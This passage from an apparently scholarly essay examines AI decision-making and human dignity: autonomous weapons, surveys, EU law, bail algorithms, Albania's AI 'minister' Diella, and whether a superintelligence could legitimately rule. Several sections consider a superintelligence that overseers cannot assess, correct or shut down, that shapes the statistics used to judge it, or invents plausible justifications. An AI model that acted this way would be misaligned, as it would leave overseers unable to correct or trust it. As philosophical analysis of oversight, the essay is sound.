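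An engineer could program a weapon to spare soldiers who are holding up their trousers, and such a soldier would survive just as he would if a person had spared him. But he would not get another person's recognition, which Heyns and Asaro think he is owed. Most weapons operated by people don't allow for that recognition either. A pilot several kilometres up, for example, can't see whether a man is holding up his trousers. In *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argues that it makes no difference to the victims' dignity whether the bombs come from a piloted aircraft or an autonomous one.

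Amanda Sharkey reaches a similar conclusion in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), but still opposes the weapons. Sharkey thinks campaigners shouldn't rely on dignity alone, because the word has several meanings and many of the arguments based on it apply to other weapons too. Clearer objections are that the weapons may fail to tell civilians from soldiers, that nobody may be accountable when they do, and that they could make wars easier to start.

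Heyns and Asaro could accept that shelling a town from 20 kilometres away also violates dignity. If they did, autonomy could not be what makes the killing undignified, and banning autonomous weapons would leave most of the problem in place. The dignity argument is most convincing when a machine would replace someone who could have seen the target and shown mercy, such as an infantryman or a police officer.

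Weizenbaum had a simpler rule for computer scientists, which Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) applies to autonomous weapons and armed drones: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". The rule forbids using a drone for a massacre, but not for a killing that a soldier could rightly carry out. Hibbard expects robot weapons to become more precise than human soldiers, but still thinks letting them decide to kill would set a dangerous precedent. If he is right about precision, the objection that the weapons would hit too many civilians will weaken, and the case against them will have to rest more on dignity and accountability.

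### Whether people feel less respected

Researchers can test whether a machine's decision *feels* disrespectful. In *AI Decision Making with Dignity*, Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022) asked 446 adults in North America to imagine working for a fictional company. Each read up to three short scenarios about hiring, training, work allocation, bonuses, promotion or dismissal, in which either their manager or "an AI algorithm" decided for or against them. They rated, from 1 to 5, how respectfully the decision-maker had treated them and how much it had treated them like an object.

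Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Medical AI and human dignity*, ran a similar experiment with 478 people. Some scenarios were about diagnosing skin cancer, an eye disease or an anxiety disorder, and others about who should get a kidney or a ventilator. Getting a diagnosis counted as the good outcome, because it explained the patient's symptoms. These were the average ratings in the two experiments:

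| Decision | Respect: human | Respect: AI | Dehumanisation: human | Dehumanisation: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work, in the employee's favour | 3.88 | 3.29 | 2.53 | 3.42 |
| Work, against the employee | 3.06 | 2.92 | 3.05 | 3.62 |
| Diagnosis given | 3.69 | 3.39 | 2.50 | 3.17 |
| No diagnosis given | 3.55 | 3.14 | 2.78 | 3.26 |
| Kidney or ventilator given | 3.55 | 3.37 | 2.62 | 3.31 |
| Kidney or ventilator refused | 3.06 | 2.80 | 3.01 | 3.52 |

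People found AI more dehumanising in every row. The largest gap, for good news at work, is a large effect of about nine-tenths of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers vary). The differences in respect are smaller, and are statistically significant for good news at work and both kinds of diagnosis result, but not for bad news at work or for kidneys and ventilators.

The workplace results also suggest that people can feel both respected and dehumanised by the same decision. Participants rated an algorithm that decided in their favour as more respectful than a manager who decided against them (3.29 versus 3.06), but also as more dehumanising (3.42 versus 3.05).

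These results call for some caution. The decisions about jobs and kidneys were hypothetical. The workplace study described the manager as the employee's day-to-day supervisor but described the algorithm only generically, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for being judged by someone who knows you. Four of the researchers worked on both papers. Both papers also came out before ChatGPT, so participants may have pictured something much cruder than current AI.

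Later work suggests that results matter a lot to people. In a 2025 experiment, Pfeuffer gave 929 people scenarios in which AI allocated resources, and varied the outcome, how transparent the system was, and whether the task seemed mechanical or human. Whether people got what they wanted predicted their judgments of the AI's fairness better than any other single factor. Because AI made every decision, the experiment can't show whether people would have preferred a human decision-maker.

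*Rejected by an AI*, a study of job applicants, cites earlier evidence that applicants feel they are treated worse when AI screens their CVs or interviews them, and that AI interviews can make a company seem not to care about its employees. This fits the suggestion that any insult comes from the people who put the machine in charge. *The illusion of empathy*, however, notes that AI can seem more respectful than a person. People often tell health chatbots things they would hide from a human, because they are less afraid of stigma. But a chatbot that listens has no power over them, unlike one that decides whether they get treatment.

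Research on courts is just as mixed. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* describes a survey in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts for some important judicial matters. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report an experiment in which people thought a human judge's procedure was fairer than a robot's in a consumer dispute, a bail decision and a sentencing. The gap shrank when the robot judge held a hearing and gave reasons people could understand. It seemed to come more from doubts about the robot's accuracy and thoroughness than from a sense that it hadn't listened.

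If so, much of the gap could disappear as AI improves and people learn to trust it. That would weaken any objection to machine judges based on people finding them demeaning, but not Tasioulas's argument, because people can lose standing without feeling insulted.

### What European law protects

European law protects dignity more explicitly than most. Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights reads in full: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." It binds EU institutions, and member states when they carry out EU law. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court relied on the similar first article of the German constitution to strike down a law that let the defence minister order the shooting down of a hijacked airliner, because this would treat the innocent passengers as mere objects. But that case concerned an order that a human minister would have given, and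 Article 1 of the Charter has no rule about whether a person or a machine may decide.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

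If a rule covers only decisions made "solely" by machines, a bank could have an employee click "approve" on everything the software recommends and say that a human had decided. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it held in *SCHUFA* that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. European regulators also expect the human to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. But even a loan officer who has both may be unable to follow how an AI weighed thousands of facts. She could then agree with it every time or sometimes disagree on a hunch, but in either case no person would have really considered the customer's case.

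Article 14 of the EU's AI Act tries to deal with this by requiring companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, avoid trusting it automatically, and override or stop it. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, access to benefits and some work in courts and policing. The requirement was due to apply to most of these from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

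It's unclear how much Article 14 would require for an AI that greatly outperformed its overseers. On a strict reading, nobody may sell a system for these uses if nobody can interpret its output properly. A trained operator with a list of known weaknesses and a stop button might be enough on a looser reading, but that would protect very little. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do the oversight they require, and that requiring it can make faulty systems look acceptable.

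The AI Act doesn't cover weapons, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes. It also has little to do with an AI that sets a national budget, because budgeting isn't on its list of high-risk uses. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions about individuals, so an AI could close a hospital without breaching either.

The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 member states, opened its own treaty on AI for signature in 2024. Article 7 requires each country that joins to adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy throughout the life of AI systems. This is broader than Article 14, but it lets countries choose the measures. They also have more freedom in how they deal with private companies than with public authorities, and the treaty doesn't cover national defence. A government could comply without deciding whether it may use an AI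 that none of its officials can understand.

### The people whom human error harms

Concern for people who face a machine's decision can overlook the people who suffer from human ones. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City, where judges have to predict whether defendants will come back to court. They trained an algorithm on past cases and estimated that, if it had chosen whom to release, it could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% without more defendants failing to return. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm rated the riskiest 1%.

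These are estimates, since nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose the estimates are roughly right, and a city keeps judges in charge of these decisions because it thinks a machine's decision would be undignified. A woman the algorithm would have released might then spend two months in jail and lose her job and her flat. She could reasonably object that the city's choice did not protect her dignity.

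Tasioulas would answer that bail is about more than prediction, since a judge should also consider how serious the charge is and what detention would do to the defendant's children. That is a good reason not to let a risk score settle the matter alone, but it doesn't excuse the judge for misjudging the risk. It is a reason to prefer judges only if they actually weigh the children's interests, and do it better than an AI told to consider them.

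For bail, a city could use the machine's accuracy mainly to set people free. The AI could release defendants on its own authority, but only a human judge could jail someone, after holding a hearing and giving reasons. The woman would probably go home, and anyone who went to jail would have a person to argue with. Some judges would still jail people whom the algorithm would have released. The arrangement wouldn't work for allocating a kidney, because giving it to one patient means refusing it to another.

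The case for a human decision-maker depends partly on how much harm requiring one would do, and to whom. If a machine misses far fewer cancers than doctors do, insisting on a doctor's diagnosis would sacrifice patients' lives for a procedure that most of them don't value. A hospital can use the machine and still have a doctor explain the result to the patient in person. The case for a human is stronger in criminal sentencing, because offenders are owed, among other things, a judgement from a fellow citizen, and there may be no single correct sentence.

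Keeping a person in charge is also less valuable if that person can't assess the machine's recommendations. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A defendant can be angry with a judge who signs whatever the AI recommends, but she can't explain to him why he is going to prison.

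## Does greater intelligence give a right to rule?

Legitimacy is the right to rule, as distinct from the power or skill to rule, so anyone who wants to hand government to the best performer has to explain how skill gives someone a right. The case for handing it over is that if a superintelligence would write better laws and budgets than any politician, it seems perverse to leave the job to politicians. Plato made a similar case for philosophers in the *Republic*. The same reasoning applies to a judge who can't follow an AI's reasoning. If the AI is nearly always right, perhaps she should do what it recommends.

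### The case for obeying a better judge

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that authorities exist to serve the people under them. On this "service conception", an authority is normally legitimate over someone if that person would do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement.

For example, a trawler captain has good reason not to wipe out the cod, because she wants to fish next year. But she can't tell how much the whole fleet can safely catch. If a fisheries agency can, she does better by keeping to its quota. She also has to use the quota in place of her own estimate, because if she obeyed it only when she agreed with it, she would repeat the mistakes it is meant to prevent.

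With human governments, this gives patchy authority. Raz thought that an expert pharmacologist might not be bound by the government's decisions about which drugs are safe, because the pharmacologist may know better. Nobody would know better than a superintelligence, so the gaps would close:

1. An authority is legitimate over people if following it helps them do what they already have reason to do.
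2. An aligned superintelligence would help them more than their own judgement or any human government could, in nearly everything governments do.
3. So it would have legitimate authority over nearly everything governments do.

This argument is much better than saying that clever beings deserve to be in charge. The AI would have authority only because it helped people do what they already had reason to do, such as keep their children healthy, and would lose that authority wherever it stopped helping. Citizens wouldn't need to understand how it worked, just as the captain doesn't need to understand fish population models. Refusing its help would also harm people. If its health budget would save 10,000 children whom the minister's would not, their parents could fairly ask what was so valuable about the minister's judgement.

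Raz's own conditions narrow the argument. In a 2006 essay, he limited the service conception to matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would accept a quota on cod but not a binding choice of husband, even from a matchmaker with a perfect record. So besides the second premise, a defender of AI rule has to show that when governing a country, acting on the right reasons is more important than people deciding for themselves, which the dignity objection disputes.

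Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that the service conception works only while people can judge an authority's record for themselves. The captain can see whether the cod come back, but citizens under a superintelligence would have to compare their lives with what would have happened without it, after it had changed almost everything they might use for the comparison. It could also predict which statistics they would look at and shape those statistics. Rost still considers the service conception the most promising route to legitimacy for an AI authority, but legitimacy becomes harder to establish this way as the AI gets further ahead of the people checking it.

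### Experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than others does not by itself give someone the right to rule them. He calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A nutritionist may know exactly what her brother should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to control his diet.

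Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which. He also wants political procedures to make good decisions. If that didn't matter, countries could settle everything by tossing a coin. But he holds that nobody may rule others without a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view, which roughly means every reasonable one. Rule by the educated fails this test. Even if graduates know more about politics, they may also share prejudices that nobody has identified yet, and a reasonable person could refuse to be governed by them for that reason.

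A superintelligence might have a stronger claim to expertise than graduates do. If its forecasts about disease, crime and growth came true year after year, it would become unreasonable to doubt its expertise on those subjects. But people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about how much growth to give up for cleaner rivers, or whether criminals deserve to suffer, and a good forecasting record doesn't entitle anyone to settle such questions for everybody else. So the worry about hidden prejudice is partly specific to human experts, but being right doesn't give a machine the authority to rule any more than it gives a person that authority.

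Estlund does allow for authority without consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help her with the injured. Estlund thinks that if it would be wrong for him to refuse, she has authority over him even though he never agreed to it. An AI could claim the same authority if it were the only thing able to evacuate a city before a flood. But the flight attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive, and it never extended to other matters, such as how the passengers vote. To justify permanent AI rule this way, one would have to treat ordinary government as a permanent emergency.

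### Guardians without human failings

Rule by people who know best is traditionally called "guardianship", and the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote one of its main modern critiques in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Guardians would need to understand what is good for people, know how to bring it about, and have the virtue to do it even when something else would suit them better. Dahl thought no identifiable group of people came close to meeting these requirements. Experts usually know one field well, while political decisions involve many, and people with unchecked power tend to start serving themselves.

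Much of this critique is about human beings. Rost notes that a superintelligence might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no guardian could have. An aligned one would also have the virtue, more or less by definition, and it would have no relatives to favor with jobs. Citizens would still need a way to tell an aligned guardian from one that behaved well only until they could no longer remove it, but that is a verification problem that researchers might solve.

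The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends democracy by arguing that a large and varied group of people, reasoning together, can outperform a few very able ones because its members notice different things. That may well be true of humans, but it would be risky to rest the case against AI rule on it, since a superintelligence could probably notice most of what the group would.

Other parts of Dahl's case don't depend on the guardians being human. He objected to comparing rulers to doctors, because a patient who follows her doctor's advice keeps the final say and can go to another doctor, while guardians would take the final say from the people they rule. He also thought that people develop as responsible adults partly by governing themselves, which they couldn't do under guardians.

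Almost every policy trades one good for another or accepts some risk for a benefit, and Dahl denied that any science could determine the right balance. A superintelligence might know exactly how much risk each citizen would accept, but it would still need a rule for combining millions of different answers. Someone would have to decide, for instance, how much extra weight Hibbard's formula gives to the least satisfied. A reasonable person could doubt, as Tasioulas does, that such questions always have a correct answer, which raises Estlund's problem again.

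### Reasons that citizens can follow

John Rawls's objection would apply even to a ruler who got every trade-off right. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he holds that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, could reasonably be expected to endorse. On the most basic political questions, those in power must be able to give "public reasons", which people with different religions and philosophies could all accept. Rawls would not let them rely even on elaborate economic theories that economists still dispute. If an AI abolished jury trials because of a ten-million-step argument that nobody could honestly summarise, the decision would fail Rawls's test even if every step were correct.

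This objection rests on people's limited ability to follow a ruler's reasoning, so it applies even to a good ruler and is stronger against a more intelligent one. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to see how an AI reached its decision, from incomprehensibility, where they could see everything and still not understand it. Better research tools might fix opacity, but Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, because an AI that could reason only in ways people can follow would lose the advantage that made it worth putting in charge.

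That seems too quick, because finding a good answer is often far harder than understanding why it is good. Few people could have invented vaccination, but most can grasp why it works. A superintelligence could search through a billion possible pension reforms by methods no one understands, and then propose only those it could honestly justify in a few pages. It would have to pass over some better reforms that it couldn't explain, but it would keep much of its advantage. The harder problem is checking that the justification is honest, because a system that is very good at explaining could also be very good at making up reasons. Rawls's test also covers only constitutional essentials and basic justice, so it wouldn't stop an AI from running the electricity grid.

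The philosopher John Danaher applied similar concerns to AI in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means rule by algorithm. Danaher argues that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it, and that algorithms increasingly prevent both. Governments adopt them anyway because they often get better results, so the threat grows as the technology improves.

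Danaher considered whether societies could resist algocracy or adapt to it. Banning the algorithms would mean giving up their better results. The adaptations he considered were having people review the algorithms' decisions, enhancing human minds, giving citizens technology to watch those who watch them, and pairing each person with their own algorithms. He doubted that any of these would be enough. Pairing people with algorithms looks more promising now than it did in 2016, since anyone with a phone can ask an AI to explain a tax bill in plain language. But a citizen who relies on one AI to explain what another is doing has to trust the AI giving the explanation, and can understand a decision without having had any part in making it.

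### What, how and who

Three questions from the philosopher Seth Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) are useful for sorting these objections. For any exercise of power through AI, Lazar asks what the power is for, how those who have it use it, and who has it.

The "what" question is about ends, such as reducing poverty. The "how" question is about procedure, including whether decision-makers treat like cases alike, whether people can find out why a decision went against them and challenge it, and whether anyone can remove a decision-maker who keeps behaving badly. The "who" question is about authority. Lazar thinks that the more an institution affects a group of people, the more important it is that the authority to run it comes from them. Raz's service conception is mostly about "what". Rawls is concerned with "how", Estlund with "who", and Danaher with both "how" and "who".

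Lazar illustrates the "who" question with the contact-tracing apps of the Covid-19 pandemic. A central database of who had met whom would have helped health workers trace infections but reduced privacy. The apps could work well only through the Bluetooth system that Apple and Google had built into their phones, and the two companies chose a decentralised design that could not feed into manual tracing. They may have struck the right balance between privacy and health, but Lazar objects that the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

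The complaint is just as strong if the companies chose well. Pointing to good results therefore answers only the "what" question. Lazar thinks that one party's power over another always raises objections from freedom, equality and collective self-government because of the relationship itself, however the power is used. Suppose an AI sets nurses' pay and gives them a 10% rise. The nurses are better off, but however large the rise, they couldn't have challenged a cut, and they never agreed to let the AI decide.

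Lazar accepts that good results might override these objections. If AI rule were the only way to end a famine, it could be right to tolerate it. But the objections would still apply, so the government would owe people an explanation of why nothing less would do, and it should restore their control once the famine was over. On this view, a superintelligence's results could at most excuse its rule, and only very good results could excuse making it permanent.

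The AI may not be the one with the power. According to Lazar, an AI system very probably has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could have acted differently and is not under anyone else's effective control. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude already have some power over their users in this sense. If someone does control the system, the power belongs to them and the AI is their instrument. A working override therefore leaves open whether the person or group holding it should rule.

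### Rost's six tests

Rost tries to turn these ideas into a checklist for any proposal to give an AI a governing role, and applies it to a fairly modest one. In this proposal, a superintelligence has a limited job under a constitution, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty, and existing governments keep everything else. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the AI's role, and must regularly vote to renew it. Rost also assumes that the AI at least tries to do its job, so the remaining problems are not due to misalignment.

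The table gives the six tests, an existing institution that Rost uses to illustrate each, and how the superintelligence does.

| Test | What it asks | Existing comparison | The superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its power? | Risk-scoring software in Wisconsin's criminal courts | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, make it answer and penalise it? | Central banks | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
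| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Unsolved, and depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels cannot? | National parliaments' objections to draft EU laws | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |
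| Resilience | Does the rest of government cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better institutions might repair |

By a structural failure, Rost means one that would persist however engineers built the system, because it comes from the gap in ability itself.

The comparison with central banks matters most, because defenders of AI rule often cite it. Democracies let unelected experts set interest rates because politicians are tempted to cut rates before elections. By the same reasoning, defenders argue, an unelected AI could set the budget. Rost replies that legislators can still supervise a central bank. With help from staff economists, they can check whether inflation is near its target, question the governor about it and eventually appoint someone else. These checks also work independently, so the governor still has to face the committee even if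 the bank publishes vague minutes.

Suppose a superintelligence replaces the governor. The committee sees that unemployment has fallen but can't tell whether the AI was responsible. It asks for an explanation but can't evaluate the one it gets. It considers replacing the AI but can't judge whether the replacement would do better. Each check depends on the committee's ability to assess the AI's performance, so all of them fail at once. Rost argues that legitimacy and non-domination depend on much the same ability and would fail along with accountability. This is the most valuable idea in the paper, and it could apply well before superintelligence, wherever an AI becomes too capable for its overseers to assess.

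Better institutions could deal with two of the four structural failures. One is subsidiarity. Rost expects an AI that does its limited job well to acquire more jobs, because legislatures vote to give it more, because it steps in during a crisis and nobody wants to complain afterwards, or because the borders between policy areas are vague. A constitution that is hard to amend could slow those votes, governments could agree crisis rules in advance, and an independent body could rule on borders. The other is resilience. A single AI is a single point of failure, so a country could use several that check one another. That would help less if the same company had trained them all on the same data, because they might make the same mistakes.

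Rost thinks legitimacy and non-domination need new political theory, because existing theories assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. The claim about non-domination assumes that people are wronged by a power they can't contest, even if it treats them kindly, and this assumption needs its own argument. The claim about legitimacy depends on superintelligences' decisions being incomprehensible to people. Rost concedes that if the decisions were merely opaque, legitimacy would become a technical problem like accountability. Legitimacy would therefore come off the list of structural failures if superintelligences could justify most of their decisions in terms that people can follow and check.

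An obvious objection is that Rost chose tests a superintelligence was bound to fail, since they come from theories of democracy and the candidate is by definition beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing well on accountability and sentencing software doing badly on legitimacy. This shows that the tests can tell human institutions apart, but not that any superintelligence could have passed. Rost's other reply is better. It admits the democratic commitments openly and asks of each failure whether the fault lies with the proposal or with the theory. Someone who cares only about results can still reject the tests, but they would need their own way of finding out whether the results were good, and would face the same problem of evidence as Raz.

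### Is one failure enough?

Rost considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any one of the six tests. This is too strict as a rule for accepting or rejecting proposals. Rost admits that real institutions don't fully satisfy all six, and the examples show this. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected to an EU bill on collective action by workers. The Commission withdrew the bill, but said it did so because governments didn't support it, not because it accepted the parliaments' objections. It could lawfully have proceeded. If that counts as failing the subsidiarity test, both the EU and the superintelligence are inadequate under Rost's rule. If it doesn't, Rost needs to say how large a shortfall counts as failure, which the paper doesn't do.

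The rule is also hard to reconcile with Rost's own account of central banks. Separate checks are valuable because one can make up for another's weakness, as when a committee hearing makes up for vague minutes. If so, a single weakness shouldn't be fatal.

The six tests also differ in importance. If an AI decides bus routes that a town council could have decided for itself, that is a failure of subsidiarity, but the council can complain and perhaps regain control of the routes. If nobody can switch the AI off, the council has no way to regain control. Proposals also have to be compared with the institutions they would replace. In a country whose judges take bribes, a flawed AI court might satisfy more of the tests than the human one does.

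A more sensible approach would weigh the failures against one another and against the alternatives, but treat the loss of the override as close to disqualifying, since people need it to repair everything else. Rost's main conclusion would still hold, because if legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all fail together, there is little left to make up for them. But this approach would allow an AI with a narrow job whose results people can check, such as forecasting floods or detecting tax fraud, even if it does poorly on one or two tests. Rost similarly suggests restricting such an AI to areas where people can judge it by outcomes.

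### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI called Diella as a minister in his cabinet. Public contracts have long been a source of scandal in Albania, and according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025), Diella was to award all of them, making tenders "100% free of corruption".

Diella began as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reports that the state's information-society agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. After the promotion, the German broadcaster DW found that Diella still greeted the portal's users as a smiling avatar that gave simple answers.

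The legal documents gave Diella a smaller role than the announcement had. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* pointed out at the time that the presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual ministry" called Diella. When the avatar gave a speech in parliament complaining that people had called it unconstitutional, it had to use Rama's speaking time. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports Rama's explanation that the decree listed Diella among his responsibilities.

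Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of two decrees. They argued, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026), that the government had created a ministry and powers with no basis in the constitution or the law. The court rejected the case on 8 October 2026, so the decrees remain in force. The text of its announcement, in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), goes through three ways in which the court might have had the power to decide the matter:

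- It can review general rules, but these provisions affected only the prime minister.
- It can settle disputes between branches of government, but the members of parliament were not a party to one.
- It can review whether someone may hold an office, but there was no actual office-holder to review.

So Rama won largely because Diella isn't a minister. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reported the court's full reasoning on 9 November. The court described Diella as a program without legal capacity that officials use to process data in public procurement, and held that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. Two dissenting judges would have struck the provisions down.

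The ruling protects accountability in one way, because Rama can't blame Diella for a decision. But it also means that the constitutional rules about who may be a minister don't apply to Diella, since it isn't one. If the software came to decide contracts in practice, with officials approving whatever it recommended, it would have a minister's influence without having met those rules.

The actor Anila Bisha, who lent Diella her face and voice, has brought a second lawsuit. Tirana Times reported in February 2026 that she was suing the government, the agency and Rama, and wanted a court to suspend Diella as a minister until it reached a final ruling. According to DW, her one-year contract covered a digital assistant, and she says nobody told her the avatar would join the cabinet.

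Diella was promised as a way to keep contracts clean. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that, by Diella's first anniversary, the agency that had developed it was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. An official can rig a tender without bribing the program by writing requirements that only one company meets. The program will then pick that company even if it applies the requirements impartially.

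Rama has since presented a new system of centralised purchasing. The Media and Information Agency's government announcement, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, states that technology will support every step while people continue to make the decisions, which is far from having an AI award every contract itself. In November 2026, 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reported that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella in the new system.

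By Lazar's conditions, Diella has little or no power of its own because people control it. Officials award the contracts, the agency maintains the software, and Prime Minister Rama is accountable for it. A company that loses a tender unfairly should find out who wrote the requirements, since a complaint about the minister for AI would go to the prime minister.

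## Would a benevolent superintelligence still be a master?

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told *Life* magazine that if computers ever got control, people might never get it back. "If we're lucky," he added, "they might decide to keep us as pets." *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) also quotes his forecast that a machine as intelligent as an average person was three to eight years away. The forecast was wrong by decades, but people still disagree about whether living as pets would be acceptable. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) notes that the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak liked the idea of being a family pet that someone always looks after.

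A dog with a kind owner gets food, walks and a warm bed. The owner also decides where it lives, when it goes out and whether it has puppies. Even if people could be happy living like that, the relationship itself might wrong them. The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom gives the best-known reason to think it would.

### Pettit on domination

Pettit calls his theory "republican" because it draws on ideas about freedom from ancient Rome. In *Republicanism* (1997), he holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

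1. It is able to interfere with the other's choices.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The other would otherwise be in a position to make those choices.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts it as interference to remove an option, penalise it or mislead someone about it. For example, an employer who can sack people for criticising the government can interfere with what they say. He dominates them even if he never sacks anyone, because they speak freely only with his permission. Pettit is mainly concerned with choices that matter for living well in a particular society, such as speaking, moving house and choosing one's friends.

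Power is arbitrary if nothing forces whoever holds it to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. It need not be cruel or random. Pettit's later work uses the clearer term "uncontrolled" instead.

Pettit gives the example of a horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose. The horse goes wherever it likes, so it is free if freedom only means that nobody interferes. But the rider can pick up the reins at will, and so still dominates the horse. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit, 2024) calls this "standby control" and compares it to the power of a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them. If freedom were only the absence of interference, slaves could make themselves freer by flattering their master into leaving them alone.

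Some interference doesn't dominate anyone. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) describes Pettit's example of a man who wants to drink less, so he gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tells her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If he asks for it tonight and she refuses, she interferes with his choice, but on terms he set. Laws can work similarly if citizens control the government that makes them.

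Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that this kind of control requires power to be "hostage to reason". A government must justify what it does to citizens, who must be able to stop it if they aren't convinced, as a last resort by overthrowing it. The horse can't make its rider explain anything, though it has a crude check on him if it can throw him.

Pettit also offers an "eyeball test". People are free in relation to one another if they can look each other in the eye without the other's power giving them good reason to be afraid or deferential. An employee who laughs at her boss's jokes for fear that he will sack her fails the test.

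### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow applies this theory to "friendly" AI, meaning a superintelligence that cares about people's interests. In outline, the argument runs:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free while something dominates them.
3. A superintelligence would dominate people even if it were friendly, because it could interfere with their choices whenever it liked.
4. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

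Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for people's good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. If an AI funds the schools that parents want, the parents have those schools only because the AI happens to agree with them.

Sparrow sees some merit in having an AI ask people what they want and then carry it out, as civil servants do for ministers, since AI can be a useful tool for goals that people choose. But if a town votes against a dam, being consulted is worth little unless the town can also stop the AI from building it. People who worry about superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power.

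The last reply is that engineers could build an AI that would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow objects that people would still be at the mercy of an AI that could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if the AI could never come to want this. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and wonders whether something so limited would be an agent. The limit might also be dangerous, because the AI's fixed idea of what is good for people could come to differ from theirs.

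This answer is weaker than the others. Simpson points out that Pettit accepts that an internal barrier to interfering can prevent domination if it is as disabling as a phobia. Someone who faints at the sight of blood can't perform surgery on you against your will, even if he wants to. An AI with an equally strong barrier might therefore not dominate anyone.

But the barrier would have to make it impossible for an AI to want to resist when people tell it to stop. An AI that merely couldn't want to harm people might still overrule them for their own good, and would then dominate them. The requirement is close to Rost's test of corrigibility, which engineers don't yet know how to meet. So Sparrow's argument applies only to superintelligences that people can't correct.

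### Being ruled by something that isn't a person

It is not obvious that anyone would lose standing if an AI governed everyone equally, but the eyeball test suggests one way they might. Sparrow expects people to try to please a superintelligence, much as dogs and cats try to please their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while wondering how it will react. They would have reason to try to please it even if it had never punished anybody.

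The philosopher Niko Kolodny would see less of a problem. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Kolodny argues that people's real objection to slavery and caste is to being *inferior* to another person. On this view, a person can be inferior only to another individual human being, so ranking someone below a company or a state is a kind of category mistake. According to Sparks and Jayaram's *Rule by Automation* (2022), Kolodny has said the same of automated systems. If that is right, a superintelligence that governed a billionaire and a cleaner alike would leave them equal to each other, with no person above either.

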